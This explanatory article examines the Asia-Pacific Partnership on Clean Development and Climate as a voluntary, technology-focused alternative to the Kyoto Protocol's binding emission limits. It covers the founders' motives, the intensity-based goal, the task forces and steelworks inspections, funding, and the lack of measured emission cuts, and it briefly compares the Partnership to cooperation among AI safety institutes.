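# Technology partnerships offered as alternatives to binding climate commitments

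## What did the Kyoto Protocol require, and what was offered instead?

In a climate technology partnership, governments agree to develop, share or spread cleaner technology without promising to limit their emissions. The best-known example is the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate (the Partnership), which the United States, Australia, Japan, China, India and South Korea announced in July 2005 and ended in 2011. At the time of the announcement, the United States and Australia were refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that put legally binding limits on industrialised countries' emissions. The Partnership's founders presented it as an addition to the treaty, but critics suspected they meant it as a replacement. Critics could suspect the same of any voluntary arrangement where a binding one might have been made, including today's cooperation among AI safety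 institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate them.

### The convention and the protocol

The Kyoto Protocol rests on an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which dates from 9 May 1992 and came into force on 21 March 1994 (United Nations, 1992). The convention's goal is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. It asked the industrialised countries listed in its Annex I to adopt policies aimed at returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. This aim was not binding, and the United States missed it. US emissions in 2000 were 14.1% above 1990 levels, according to C2ES, a research group then called the Pew Center on Global Climate Change.

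In 1995 the convention's members agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for the Annex I countries, with no new commitments for developing ones. The result was the Kyoto Protocol of 11 December 1997, which set each industrialised country's limit as a percentage of its 1990 emissions (United Nations, 1997). Five times that yearly limit is the country's "assigned amount", the total it may emit over the five years from 2008 to 2012. The European Community's figure was 92%, a cut of 8%, while Russia's was 100% and Australia's was 108%, which allowed an increase. The average cut across all the industrialised countries with targets was 5% below 1990 levels, according to *The Kyoto Protocol*, a summary by the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC).

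A country that could not cut enough at home could buy allowances from another industrialised country, or pay for projects that reduced emissions in a developing one. Each country had to file a yearly emissions inventory, and a compliance system checked the results. Once the Protocol had been in force for a country for three years, that country could give notice and leave a year later.

For the six countries that would found the Partnership, the position in July 2005 was this:

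| Country | Kyoto limit for 2008–2012 (1990 = 100) | Position in July 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | Signed, refusing to ratify |
| Australia | 108 | Signed, refusing to ratify |
| Japan | 94 | Ratified, with a binding target |
| China | None | Ratified, no target |
| India | None | Ratified, no target |
| South Korea | None | Ratified, no target |

China, India and South Korea had no targets because the convention counted them as developing countries. Its principle of "common but differentiated responsibility" places the heavier burden on the countries whose past emissions did most to cause the problem. This was fair as an account of history but a poor guide to where emissions were heading. *Climate Change* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared the ten countries with the highest emissions. It found that South Korea's energy-related carbon dioxide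 emissions had risen 231% between 1980 and 2000, against 22.5% for the United States, and projected that China's would rise another 122% by 2025.

The Protocol took more than seven years to come into force. It needed ratification by at least 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The emissions threshold was hard to reach without the United States, the group's largest emitter, and the treaty took effect only on 16 February 2005.

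When the Kyoto Protocol became law, its first targets, which covered 2008 to 2012, had less than eight years to run. Any later targets required an amendment, and Article 3 told members to begin considering them at least seven years before the first period ended, which meant by the end of 2005. The argument over what should follow Kyoto therefore began almost as soon as the Protocol took effect. Governments did not adopt a second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, until they met at Doha in December 2012. According to the UNFCCC, that amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

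### Why the United States and Australia stayed out

American opposition predates the Protocol. On 25 July 1997, during negotiations, the U.S. Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution after its two main sponsors. It advised against signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same period. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) shows 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators absent.

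The resolution had no legal force, but the United States cannot ratify a treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Protocol adopted less than five months later did not meet the resolution's condition on developing countries. It is harder to say how much hostility the vote reflected. John Kerry, Barbara Boxer and Paul Wellstone all voted yes, though none of them opposed climate policy. A senator could support the resolution either as a negotiating position to get China and India into a deal or as a way to prevent one. President Clinton's administration signed the Protocol anyway, but the United States had still not ratified it when George W. Bush took office in 2001 (State Department's International Information Programs, 2001).

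In a letter dated 13 March, published by the White House as *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), Bush opposed the Protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. He cited the Senate's 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus against Kyoto, though the vote took place before the Protocol's text existed. He also rejected mandatory carbon dioxide limits for American power plants, and said he was optimistic that the United States and its allies could develop technologies and market incentives to address climate change. On 28 March he announced that the United States would not implement the Protocol. Coon (2001) defended the decision in *Why President Bush Is Right to Abandon the Kyoto Protocol*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

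Bush offered the alternative eleven months later, in a speech on 14 February 2002 that The White House's *President Announces Clear Skies & Global Climate Change Initiatives* (2002) reproduces. He recommitted the United States to the 1992 convention and set a voluntary goal of cutting the country's greenhouse gas intensity, its emissions per unit of economic output, by 18% in ten years. He put the cost of Kyoto at up to $400 billion and 4.9 million jobs. He promised not to interfere with countries that chose to ratify, but said he would work with developing nations to show the world "a better approach", and he offered intensity as a measure they could accept without giving up growth. The Partnership grew out of this approach three years later.

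Australia's refusal followed from the American one. On 5 June 2002, the day after Japan ratified, Prime Minister John Howard told parliament why Australia would not. According to the transcript in Scoop's *Australian Hansard* (2002), he argued that a treaty without the United States and the developing countries would push dirty industries and their jobs out of Australia and into countries with no limits. His cabinet formally decided in July not to ratify unless someone could show that ratification was in the national interest. According to The New Daily's *Cabinet papers* (2023), ministers noted that Washington had rejected Kyoto and did "not yet have a clear international strategy".

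The Australian case is odd because the target was easy to meet. National Archives of Australia's *The 2002 Cabinet papers in context* describes the 108 target as a special deal, and adds that a sharp one-off fall in emissions from land clearing had already put the country in a strong position to meet it. Cabinet was advised that emissions would reach about 111 without new policies, and The New Daily gives the final figure as 104. According to the Cabinet papers, the overall costs "could be low". Howard's government said it would meet the target but refused to be bound by it. Its stated objection was to a legal obligation that competitors did not share, and a technology partnership would impose no such obligation on anyone.

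### What an intensity goal allows

Total emissions are the product of two numbers:

emissions = emissions intensity × economic output

If emissions intensity falls by 18% over ten years while the economy grows 3% a year, output rises by about 34% and emissions by about 10% (0.82 × 1.34 ≈ 1.10), even though the country has met its goal. An 18% cut over a decade is roughly 2% a year, so emissions rise whenever the economy grows faster than that. To hold emissions level at 3% growth, intensity would have to fall by about 26% over the decade.

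Estimates at the time were slightly higher because they assumed slightly faster growth. C2ES calculated that the goal would let US emissions rise 12% by 2012, and the Center for Public Integrity reported an estimate of 14% from the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank. By C2ES's figures, the United States would have emitted the equivalent of 2,155 million tonnes of carbon in 2012. Its Kyoto limit, before any trading, would have been about 1,554 million tonnes a year (93% of the 1990 figure of 1,671 million), so the goal allowed nearly 40% more emissions than the treaty.

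The goal also required little beyond what was already happening. US emissions intensity had fallen 21% in the 1980s and 16% in the 1990s, with no target, as the economy grew more efficient and moved from heavy industry to services. GAO reported that it would probably fall another 14% by 2012 without any new policy, so the goal added four percentage points. Bush had said that meeting the goal would keep more than 500 million tonnes of greenhouse gases out of the air. GAO confirmed the number and reported that it was 2% of the total of 23,162 million tonnes. By 2006 the margin had shrunk, as EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, projected a 17% fall with no extra effort.

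There is still a case for measuring intensity. Nobody can forecast growth ten years ahead, and a fixed limit costs more to meet in a boom than in a slump, while an intensity goal lets emissions rise and fall with output. For a poor country that expects to grow at 8% a year, a fixed limit near current emissions comes close to requiring it to stay poor. Bush's chief economist, Hubbard (2002), in *Realism in Cutting Emissions*, called the approach "far more workable" than Kyoto's. A sufficiently strict intensity goal would also cut total emissions. The American goal was too lenient and carried no consequences if missed, although Bush said he might add broad market-based programmes if progress by 2012 fell short.

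U.S. emissions fell 1.5% in 2006 while the economy grew 2.9%, and Bush (2007), in *Statement on the Energy Information Administration's Report*, said the country was well ahead of his goal. Reuters' *U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions Fall 10% Since 2005* reports a drop of nearly 10% between 2005 and 2012, and attributes the 2012 part of that drop mostly to lower energy use and a switch from coal to natural gas. The goal would have allowed the 10% rise in the worked example, but emissions fell, at least partly because of cheap gas, which was not the result of any climate goal.

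### Technology-oriented agreements

The intensity goal was a national policy, and it still concerned emissions. The United States went on to offer other countries technology-oriented agreements. *International technology-oriented agreements to address climate change* (de Coninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) supplies this standard term for international agreements whose members commit to research, demonstrate, fund or require the use of technology. Such an agreement may ultimately aim to lower emissions, but it contains no promise about their level, in total or per unit of output. The study sorts these agreements into four types.

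- **Knowledge sharing and coordination.** Members meet, exchange information and perhaps align their research plans or measurement standards. In the Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum, which the United States launched in 2003, governments compare notes on capturing and storing carbon dioxide.
- **Research, development and demonstration.** Members carry out or fund joint projects, as in the ITER fusion reactor.
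- **Technology transfer.** Money and equipment flow, mostly from richer countries to poorer ones. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, finances projects of this sort.
- **Deployment mandates, standards and incentives.** Members require or reward the use of a technology. The European Union's renewables directive is an example.

Agreements under this label vary widely in what they oblige members to do. Joining the Carbon Sequestration Leadership Forum required little beyond sending delegates to two meetings a year, while a mandate can force an industry to replace its equipment. De Coninck and colleagues place the Partnership in the knowledge-sharing group, which they call the least demanding of the four and expect to do little to reduce emissions by itself.

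### Complement, substitute and displacement

A technology agreement complements a binding target when a country has both, as Japan did when it joined the Partnership with a Kyoto limit of 94 percent of its base-year emissions. It is a substitute when a country has the agreement instead of a target, as the United States did. Economists have a reason to prefer the combination. Polluters do not pay for the damage their emissions cause, and inventors do not collect the full benefit of their inventions. A policy that corrects one of these failures leaves most of the other uncorrected.

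Displacement is harder to establish because it is a causal claim. A weaker arrangement displaces a binding commitment if governments would have made that commitment, or a deeper one, had the weaker arrangement not existed. A substitute may displace nothing, since a government that joins a technology partnership and praises it as the better way might have refused a binding target anyway. A complement can displace a good deal if a country that already has a target uses the partnership to justify accepting a weaker target next time. An arrangement that makes a later binding commitment more likely is a stepping stone.

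The Senate voted in 1997, Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001 and Howard's cabinet decided in 2002, so the Partnership, announced in July 2005, cannot have caused any of those refusals. At most, it made them easier to maintain. The new commitments it could have displaced were mainly those for the years after 2012, which the Protocol required governments to begin discussing within five months of the announcement.

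## Who founded the Asia-Pacific Partnership, and why did each country join?

The six founding governments announced the Partnership on 28 July 2005 during a regional security forum in Vientiane, Laos. The Kyoto Protocol had been in force for just over five months, and its members were due to meet in Montreal at the end of the year to begin discussing what should follow its first targets. Bush (2005), in *Statement on the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate*, called the Partnership "results-oriented" and said it would speed up the use of cleaner technology while reducing poverty.

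The six countries negotiated in private. Australia's environment minister, Ian Campbell, disclosed the plan a day early and said that his government and Washington had worked on it for twelve months. James Connaughton, chair of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, put the time at five or six months in the White House's *Press Briefing by Conference Call with James Connaughton* (2005). An unnamed diplomat told the Associated Press that the countries had settled the text in Honolulu on 20 and 21 June. If so, they agreed on it before Bush met the other G8 leaders in July at Gleneagles, where the British prime minister, Tony Blair, was pressing him to act on climate change. The news appeared to surprise Blair's office, according to a press report that the White House circulated on the day of the announcement.

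The members postponed their first meeting, which they had planned to hold in Australia in November, just before the Montreal talks. Brahic, a reporter for the news site SciDev.Net, quoted a Greenpeace campaigner who took the delay as a sign that the partners were less keen than the Australian government had claimed. Ministers met in Sydney on 11 and 12 January 2006. They adopted a Charter and set up eight task forces, on aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, cleaner fossil energy, coal mining, power generation and transmission, renewable energy, and steel. Canada became the seventh member on 15 October 2007, at the second ministerial meeting in New Delhi.

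### What the Charter asked of its members

The 2006 Charter of the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate established the partnership as a "voluntary, non-legally binding framework" for developing and spreading cleaner technology. A committee with up to three representatives from each country governed it by consensus, so any member could block a decision. The US government supplied the secretariat. Each government chose which activities to join and what money or staff to contribute, if any. The members agreed to deal with patents and other intellectual property case by case.

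| | Kyoto Protocol | Partnership Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on emissions | Binding, for industrialised countries | None |
| Timetable | 2008–2012 | None |
| Checks | Yearly inventories and a compliance system | Members assess their own progress |
| Leaving | A year's notice, once three years have passed | 90 days' notice at any time |

The members agreed to look for ways to reduce their "greenhouse gas intensities", the measure used in Bush's 2002 goal. The word "emissions" does not appear in the Charter or in the declaration that the governments had issued in Vientiane, *Vision Statement of Australia, China, India, Japan, the Republic of Korea* (2005).

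The omission was deliberate. When a reporter asked whether the Partnership would have Kyoto-style targets or carbon trading, Connaughton said he did not envision either. He hoped members would set goals for particular technologies, as they had in an existing methane programme, which aimed to cut the equivalent of 50 million tonnes of carbon by 2015. The Charter contained no goals of this kind, which outsiders could have checked, and Connaughton confirmed that the Partnership was starting without any new programmes.

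The U.S. Department of State's *Briefing* (2006), held a week before the Sydney meeting, defended the Partnership on the grounds that Kyoto gave some countries targets without settling how they would meet them. The Partnership would bring together the people who choose the equipment for power stations and cement works. Many of them had never met their foreign counterparts, because cement and electricity are mostly domestic businesses. New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment, in *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate*, described industry's role as unusual, since companies took part as the equals of governments and the members expected them to lead and pay for the work.

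### "Complement, but not replace"

Under the last sentence of the vision statement, the Partnership would be "consistent with and contribute to" its members' efforts under the UN climate convention, and would "complement, but not replace, the Kyoto Protocol". The wording differs because all six countries belonged to the convention, but the United States and Australia had refused Kyoto and could hardly promise to help carry it out. "Complement" is weaker than "contribute to", since one arrangement can complement another just by covering different ground. This allowed the two countries to sign without endorsing Kyoto, while Japan could sign without withdrawing its support for the protocol.

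In Vientiane, the two governments outside Kyoto kept to the agreed position. Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, said that "we are not detracting from Kyoto in any way at all". United Press International reported his remark under the headline *U.S. unveils Kyoto alternative plan* (2005). Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, said that nobody should see the pact as a competitor to Kyoto.

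Other Australian ministers were blunter. Campbell had said the day before that Kyoto was "entirely ineffective" and that the world had to find something that worked better. John Howard, the prime minister, called the new pact "superior to the Kyoto Protocol" in fairness and effectiveness. After the Sydney meeting, *Complementing Kyoto*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine *Down To Earth*, quoted an Australian minister as saying that Kyoto "does not -- and will not -- work". The article gave the speaker Howard's name but Downer's job, so it could have been either man.

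In the Australian government's press release, *Australia Joins new Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate*, Howard, Downer and colleagues (2005) repeat the "complement" sentence and also announce "a new path for global agreements to emerge", based on technology. The two claims are compatible because Kyoto's existing targets ran only until 2012. A government could leave those targets in place while offering a different model for whatever came next, which would not reassure Kyoto's supporters.

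Connaughton denied that this was the American plan. He said that talks about the period after 2012 would continue in the UN process, separately from the Partnership. When a reporter asked him whether the Partnership was the American alternative to Kyoto, he said no, to laughter. Another asked what "complement" could mean for countries that were not in Kyoto. He replied that four of the six partners had ratified the treaty and that the Partnership would help them carry out their commitments. But by his own count only one of those four had specific obligations, so his explanation fitted only Japan.

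McGee and Taplin, the scholars who have followed the Partnership longest, take the Australian remarks as the better guide to the founders' intentions. *The Role of the Asia-Pacific Partnership in Discursive Contestation* (2009) describes it as part of Bush and Howard's strategy, after rejecting Kyoto, of making voluntary agreements outside the UN negotiations. McGee groups it with other small climate forums that the United States and Australia started while they opposed binding targets. In 2006, the pair had warned that the mere existence of such arrangements could weaken the incentive to take part in the UN process. But *The Asia-Pacific Partnership* (Taplin and McGee, 2010) suggests that it could still complement Kyoto, for example through joint emissions trading, if its members found enough money, measured the emissions they saved and drew the United States back towards the UN talks. Their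 case about the founders' intentions is persuasive, because the Australian ministers said much of it themselves.

### The United States and Australia

For the United States, the Partnership followed through on Bush's 2001 promise that technology was the way forward. When reporters asked whether it was the "other idea" he had been offering since then, Connaughton said that it fulfilled the president's vision. Connaughton also talked a good deal about trade. American companies wanted to sell equipment in Asia, and the Partnership would work on the tariffs, regulations and financing rules that hindered them.

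The United States also had a diplomatic motive. The *Financial Times* observed on the day of the announcement that China and India were the main battleground of climate politics, and that they would isolate the United States if they backed Kyoto. A partnership that included both countries made this less likely. It also partly addressed the Senate's old complaint that China and India had been left out. But the senators had wanted commitments from developing countries, and the Partnership didn't ask any member for commitments.

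Australia was the world's biggest coal exporter. Coal earned the country about 24 billion Australian dollars a year and generated some 80% of its electricity. Howard said that finding ways to burn coal with lower emissions was in the national interest. Bob Brown, who led the Australian Greens, called the partnership "a coal pact", noting that four of its members were among the world's largest coal producers. Clive Hamilton of the Australia Institute, a think tank, thought the partnership's purpose was to hide the government's failure to cut emissions at home.

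A policy that serves commercial interests can still be useful. China and India were going to burn a great deal of coal with or without Australia's help, and more efficient power stations would emit less for each unit of electricity. But the most ambitious technology on offer, capturing carbon dioxide and burying it, was still experimental, and the Charter did not oblige power companies to pay for it.

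### China, India and South Korea

China, India and South Korea had ratified Kyoto without taking on emissions targets, so they gave up nothing by joining. The Partnership offered them contact with foreign companies and a friendly forum with the United States, and they could leave with three months' notice.

India's hesitations are the best recorded. Parikh, the head of an Indian research institute, attended the Sydney meeting with some qualms and wrote about the Partnership in *A rival to the Kyoto Protocol?* (2006). India was benefiting from Kyoto and had submitted 225 projects to the treaty's carbon credit scheme, more than any other country. The Partnership had no funds or technology of its own and treated patents as sacrosanct, but it offered a place to do business with the heads of large companies. Parikh also describes growing pressure on India to act, even though it emitted about one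 tonne of carbon dioxide per person, against a world average of four. India joined on the stated condition that the Partnership would leave every country's UN commitments unchanged, "without supplanting the Kyoto Protocol in any manner".

India's relations with the United States probably also influenced its decision to join. A week before the announcement, the United States offered India cooperation on civil nuclear power, and Connaughton named that offer as the kind of bilateral deal the Partnership might widen. This does not show that India joined in exchange for the nuclear offer.

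South Korea's foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, later the UN secretary-general, spoke of sustaining growth and developing energy-efficient technology. South Korea also had another reason to be interested in a model without targets. It was the richest of the three, and the news agency Asia Pulse was already reporting, wrongly as it turned out, that it would have to accept a Kyoto target from 2013.

The public account of China's position came from American officials. Harlan Watson, the chief US climate negotiator, said Beijing had made clear that economic development came first. China also had its own plan to improve the efficiency of its coal-fired power stations by up to 20% by 2010, which fitted the Partnership. Better equipment would help it meet that goal and save fuel, whatever happened in the climate talks.

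Down To Earth was only half right to object that the Partnership dropped the principle of common but differentiated responsibility and so shifted the moral burden onto India and China. The members affirmed the principles of the UN convention, which include that one, and gave developing countries no new duties. But the principle had force under Kyoto because rich countries had heavier duties, and the Partnership gave its rich members none.

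### Japan

Japan had more to explain than the other founders, because it was the only one with a Kyoto target, a cut of 6% from 1990 levels, and the treaty was named after its former capital. It was also the last of the six to join, and did so at the last minute. Some early British press reports listed the United States, Australia, China, India and South Korea but omitted Japan. According to an internal State Department memo, the White House environment council at first feared Japanese involvement because it expected Japan to push for emission targets and other "anti-growth" provisions like those in Kyoto.

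Japan did not get targets into the text, and parts of its government did not want them there. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which represented manufacturers' interests, had long fought over climate policy with the younger and weaker Ministry of the Environment.

Japanese manufacturers disliked Kyoto because their main competitors and customers, in the United States and China, had no limits to meet. They also thought the 1990 baseline was unfair, because it gave them no credit for the big efficiency gains their factories had made in the 1970s, after the oil shocks. Keidanren, the main business federation, opposed carbon taxes and emissions trading, and in 1997 it had announced its own voluntary plan, partly to head off regulation. The Partnership looked like the same voluntary approach on an international scale, with American and Chinese companies included. It also gave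 Japanese steel and cement makers, who were among the most efficient in the world, a chance to show their methods abroad. Japan went on to chair the steel and cement task forces, and METI hosted them.

Japan's Ministry of the Environment saw Kyoto differently. In a 2004 report, it credited the treaty with domestic climate policies that Japan might never have agreed on without a target, and it wanted the next agreement to include some kind of numerical target too. But it also considered the other large emitters indispensable, and it did not oppose a forum that brought them in. The government's official statement, which the ministry published, repeats the promise to complement Kyoto. Akio Takemoto, a climate official at the ministry, told reporters that "Kyoto remains in place" and that the new initiative was about transferring technology to developing countries.

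The foreign ministry had to protect both Japan's reputation as an environmental leader and its alliance with the United States. It sided with METI on the Partnership, mainly for the sake of the alliance. Leaving the UN process was never a serious option, since the public strongly supported Kyoto and two national newspapers, the *Asahi* and the *Mainichi*, repeatedly argued for staying in it. All three ministries could accept membership of both the Partnership and the UN process.

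Japan's choice is therefore poor evidence that the Partnership turned a government against binding targets. In 2004, the year before the Partnership was announced, METI had already argued that Kyoto's successor need not copy its national caps, and should cover every large emitter and apply common standards to competing industries. Japan later promoted a sectoral approach in the UN talks, in which countries would add up the cuts possible in each industry, such as steel or cement, and use the totals to negotiate national limits. The Partnership also worked industry by industry, but its members never turned the results into binding targets. It gave METI and Keidanren a chance to try out ideas they already held.

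### Canada

Canada also had a Kyoto target when it joined. In July 2005, when the Liberal government was about to host the Montreal talks, its foreign minister, Pierre Pettigrew, welcomed the pact as a complement to Kyoto but said that he was "still waiting for the meat". Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister, announced in August 2007 that he wanted Canada to join. The *Toronto Star* described the members as opponents of mandatory emission goals. Membership gave Harper a climate policy that he could share with the United States, Canada's largest trading partner. It required no new limits, but it did not release Canada from its Kyoto target.

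### First reactions

Brahic reported on 28 July that many people saw the partnership as "an empty deal". Jennifer Morgan of the environmental group WWF compared a climate agreement without limits on pollution to a peace plan that allows shooting. The European Commission's spokeswoman doubted that a voluntary agreement would have much effect and said it could not replace a commitment like Kyoto's. Jeff Fiedler of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, said that the United States already had bilateral agreements for sharing technology with these countries, and that companies would have little reason to buy cleaner equipment until governments set mandatory limits. He thought the real aim was to complicate the talks in Montreal.

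Some of the critics were not reflexively hostile to Bush's party or to business. Senator John McCain, a Republican whose proposal to cap American emissions had won 38 of the Senate's 100 votes that June, dismissed the Partnership as "nothing more than a nice little public relations ploy". Two years later, *The Economist* was still calling it a "patent fig-leaf" for the American and Australian refusal to ratify Kyoto.

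Others were more willing to give the partnership a chance. Sir David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, doubted that it could work without caps on emissions but told the BBC that people should see it as a sign of progress. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the UN's scientific panel on climate change, said there was room for both arrangements as long as the new one did not distract from Kyoto. Singapore's foreign minister welcomed American leadership, saying that no effort could be effective without the United States.

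The Partnership had academic supporters too. Kellow (2006), in *A new process for negotiating multilateral environmental agreements?*, started from the view that Kyoto had failed because two rich countries had stayed out and China and India were unwilling to accept limits under any extension. Fujiwara (2007), in *The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate*, thought the group's work on benchmarks and efficiency measures could be useful well beyond its members.

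Parikh called the Partnership second best. She would have preferred to see the United States and Australia in the Kyoto Protocol, but she thought they had been bystanders for too long and, having joined the Partnership, would now have to show that it worked. Lawrence (2007), in *The Asia Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate (AP6)*, also saw promise in a forum that brought the United States and Japan together with China and India, because the UN treaties had done little to spread technology. But he expected it to remain a distraction unless its members put far more money into its projects.

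## What did the Partnership do, and what did it achieve?

Officials and business people worked together in the Partnership's eight task forces, under a Policy and Implementation Committee that the United States chaired. The Asia-Pacific Partnership's own fact sheet from 2009 names the countries in charge and gives examples of the work:

| Task force | Chair | Co-chair | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
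| Aluminium | Australia | United States | Managing the waste from bauxite |
| Buildings and appliances | South Korea | United States | Common standards for efficient lighting |
| Cement | Japan | Canada | Turning waste into fuel for kilns |
| Cleaner fossil energy | Australia | China | Carbon capture at coal-fired power stations |
| Coal mining | United States | India | Health and safety in mines |
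| Power generation and transmission | United States | China | Sharing good practice among power companies |
| Renewable energy and distributed generation | Canada | Australia | Promoting solar power |
| Steel | Japan | India | Wider use of cleaner steelmaking equipment |

The task forces proposed projects, and the Partnership's committee approved them. In *Testimony of James L. Connaughton*, Connaughton (2006) told a US Senate committee that each country sent two senior officials and two business leaders to each task force, for a total of about 24 people per task force. About 300 people met in Berkeley, California, in April 2006 to start drafting plans. That October, the Partnership's committee endorsed nearly 100 projects at a meeting in Jeju, South Korea. Companies took part in almost all of them and ran some on their own.

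Connaughton counted non-profit organisations among the American members, but environmental campaigners seem to have been absent. *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization* (Yu, 2019) cites McGee and Taplin, who found no public evidence that campaigners attended any committee or task force meeting.

### Inspecting steelworks

The steel task force's "performance diagnosis" was one of the Partnership's flagship projects. It was based on the idea that a steelworks in China or India might be wasting fuel because its managers did not know how much better equipment could save, and that engineers from more efficient plants could visit and tell them. Japanese steelmakers had less energy left to save per tonne of steel than those in any other country, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Fujimoto (2015).

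The U.S. Department of State's *Steel Task Force Summary of Action Plan and Projects* (2006) sets out the task force's plan. Members would find out which energy-saving equipment each country's mills already used and agree on common measures of efficiency. Experts would then visit plants and recommend changes, which members would turn into improvement plans. From January 2008, a separate project under Australian management would start deploying cleaner equipment. India had already proposed fifteen candidates for it, including systems to recover waste heat from the stoves that supply blast furnaces.

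Between 2007 and 2009, experts inspected three steelworks in China and three in India. According to METI, the Japanese industry ministry, they reported that the six plants could cut their carbon dioxide emissions by a total of about 6 million tonnes. If that is a yearly figure, as such estimates usually are, it would be a large cut for six plants, equal to about 0.3% of the State Department's figure of roughly 2 billion tonnes for the world's steel industry.

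The task force also published a free online handbook describing 42 technologies that save energy and 22 that reduce other environmental damage. Japan supplied 27 of the 64 technologies.

The 6 million tonnes were a potential saving. To achieve it, the owners had to buy and install equipment, and the Partnership had no fund to help them. Yu, who worked largely from the Partnership's own documents and project reports, records the six inspections but no resulting installations. *New Source of Global Governance Supported by Technology* (Honda and Ikawa, 2012) reports that some developing-country members had mistakenly thought they would get the equipment free, as development aid.

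It is also unclear how much of the exchange depended on the Partnership. Honda and Ikawa say regular visits between Japanese and Chinese steel plants began with an arrangement that started in July 2005, nine months before the task force began work. It also provided core material for the handbook. But the task force brought in India and the other members, and it got seven countries to agree on one way to calculate a steelworks' energy efficiency. The World Steel Association, an industry body, then took this method to steelmakers in 55 countries. That was useful because comparing plants, or later setting a standard for them, requires a common measure.

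The cement task force ran a similar project, in which Japanese experts advised factories in China and India. Its plan contained no specific targets for reducing emissions. "That's something that comes in the future," an industry source told the trade press (CemNet, *Asian climate plan*).

### The money

At the Sydney meeting in January 2006, the US energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, announced that Bush would ask Congress for $52 million for the Partnership in fiscal year 2007. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces $52 Million Request for Asia Pacific Partnership* (2006) says the United States was already spending $3 billion a year on climate technology, so the request would have added less than 2%. The administration wanted to divide the money among four agencies. Connaughton was still urging senators to support the request on 20 September, eleven days before the fiscal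 year began.

The seven governments eventually committed about $200 million, including about $65 million from the United States (McGee and Taplin, 2014, *The Asia-Pacific partnership and market-liberal discourse in global climate governance*). If these figures cover the Partnership's whole life, the United States committed little more in five years than Bush had requested for one. The $200 million averages about $1.1 million for each of the 175 projects the Partnership had endorsed by 2009. By comparison, FutureGen, a single coal-fired power station that the United States was planning as a test of carbon capture, was a $1 billion project.

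Connaughton thought this comparison missed the point. He argued that if governments spent $50 million removing barriers to trade and investment, companies would invest billions, whereas the same sum spent as a subsidy would pay for one project. A small budget does not refute this argument, since an agreement to remove a tariff costs very little to negotiate, but the argument does depend on whether companies made those investments.

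Connaughton's main example was a $58 million contract for Caterpillar, an American manufacturer, to supply a Chinese coal mine with 60 generators that run on methane from the mine. The generators were expected to avoid emissions equivalent to 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years. But the contract came out of an earlier programme, Methane to Markets, and Connaughton offered it as the kind of deal the Partnership was trying to duplicate.

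A later study suggests that the Partnership gave companies little reason to invest. Fujiwara (2012), in *Sector-specific Activities as the Driving Force towards a Low-Carbon Economy*, lists a lack of funding among the barriers participants named. Yu adds, from the same research, that companies saw no convincing direct or short-term advantage. Companies were happy to attend and learn, but most of the investment Connaughton expected would have had to come from them.

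### What the projects consisted of

The committee had endorsed 110 projects by the end of 2007 and 175 by 2009, 22 of them flagships. McGee and Taplin reviewed the project list and found that only about 5% of the initial projects, or about five of nearly 100, involved research, demonstration or deployment of technology. The others mainly collected information about an industry, spread good practice or trained people, and the seventy or so later projects followed a similar pattern. The Partnership's fact sheet nevertheless listed "technology research and demonstration" among the things its early projects emphasised.

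One of the exceptions was at Callide, a power station in Queensland, Australia. Engineers there planned to burn coal in oxygen instead of air, which produces exhaust that is mostly carbon dioxide and so makes the carbon dioxide easier to capture. On its website, the Asia-Pacific Partnership announced a ceremony on 14 November 2008 to mark the start of work on the demonstration plant. A plant to test a technology that power companies could not yet buy was much closer to what the founders had promised than a workshop was.

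The Centre of Excellence, a flagship project of the cement task force, was more typical. It offered seminars, scholarships and exchanges of skilled workers, mainly to help cement companies measure their energy use, and its activities drew more than 1,500 researchers and engineers. Yu found from its final report that the main results were training sessions and workshops. Nobody had followed up to see whether the companies' measurements improved, and the project ended without meeting its goal of filling gaps in the industry's data.

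It was reasonable to spend most of the effort on information. Existing technology can save a good deal of energy, and a company that has never heard of a machine will not buy it. Advice is cheap, so a small budget could pay for a lot of it. But ignorance was only one obstacle. The steel task force's own plan listed others, including a lack of capital, regulations, patents and weak incentives. A handbook does not address those, and Honda and Ikawa criticise the Partnership for failing to recommend policies that might have.

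### Potential savings and measured ones

Nobody appears to have measured any cut in emissions that the Partnership caused. The figures its supporters published describe what its projects could achieve. In October 2006, for example, the U.S. Department of State said that simple improvements to Indian power stations could save more than 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It also said that better control of perfluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that escape from aluminium smelters, could save the equivalent of 15 to 20 million tonnes a year in China.

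The aluminium estimate had some basis in experience. Connaughton told the Senate that American smelters had cut these emissions by about 77% per tonne of metal between 1990 and 2004, while taking part in voluntary government programmes. The Partnership's project aimed to pass on their methods. By September 2006 it had held workshops in Beijing and was preparing a training course in India. Chinese smelters may well have used what they learned, but we can't tell from the number of workshops whether they did.

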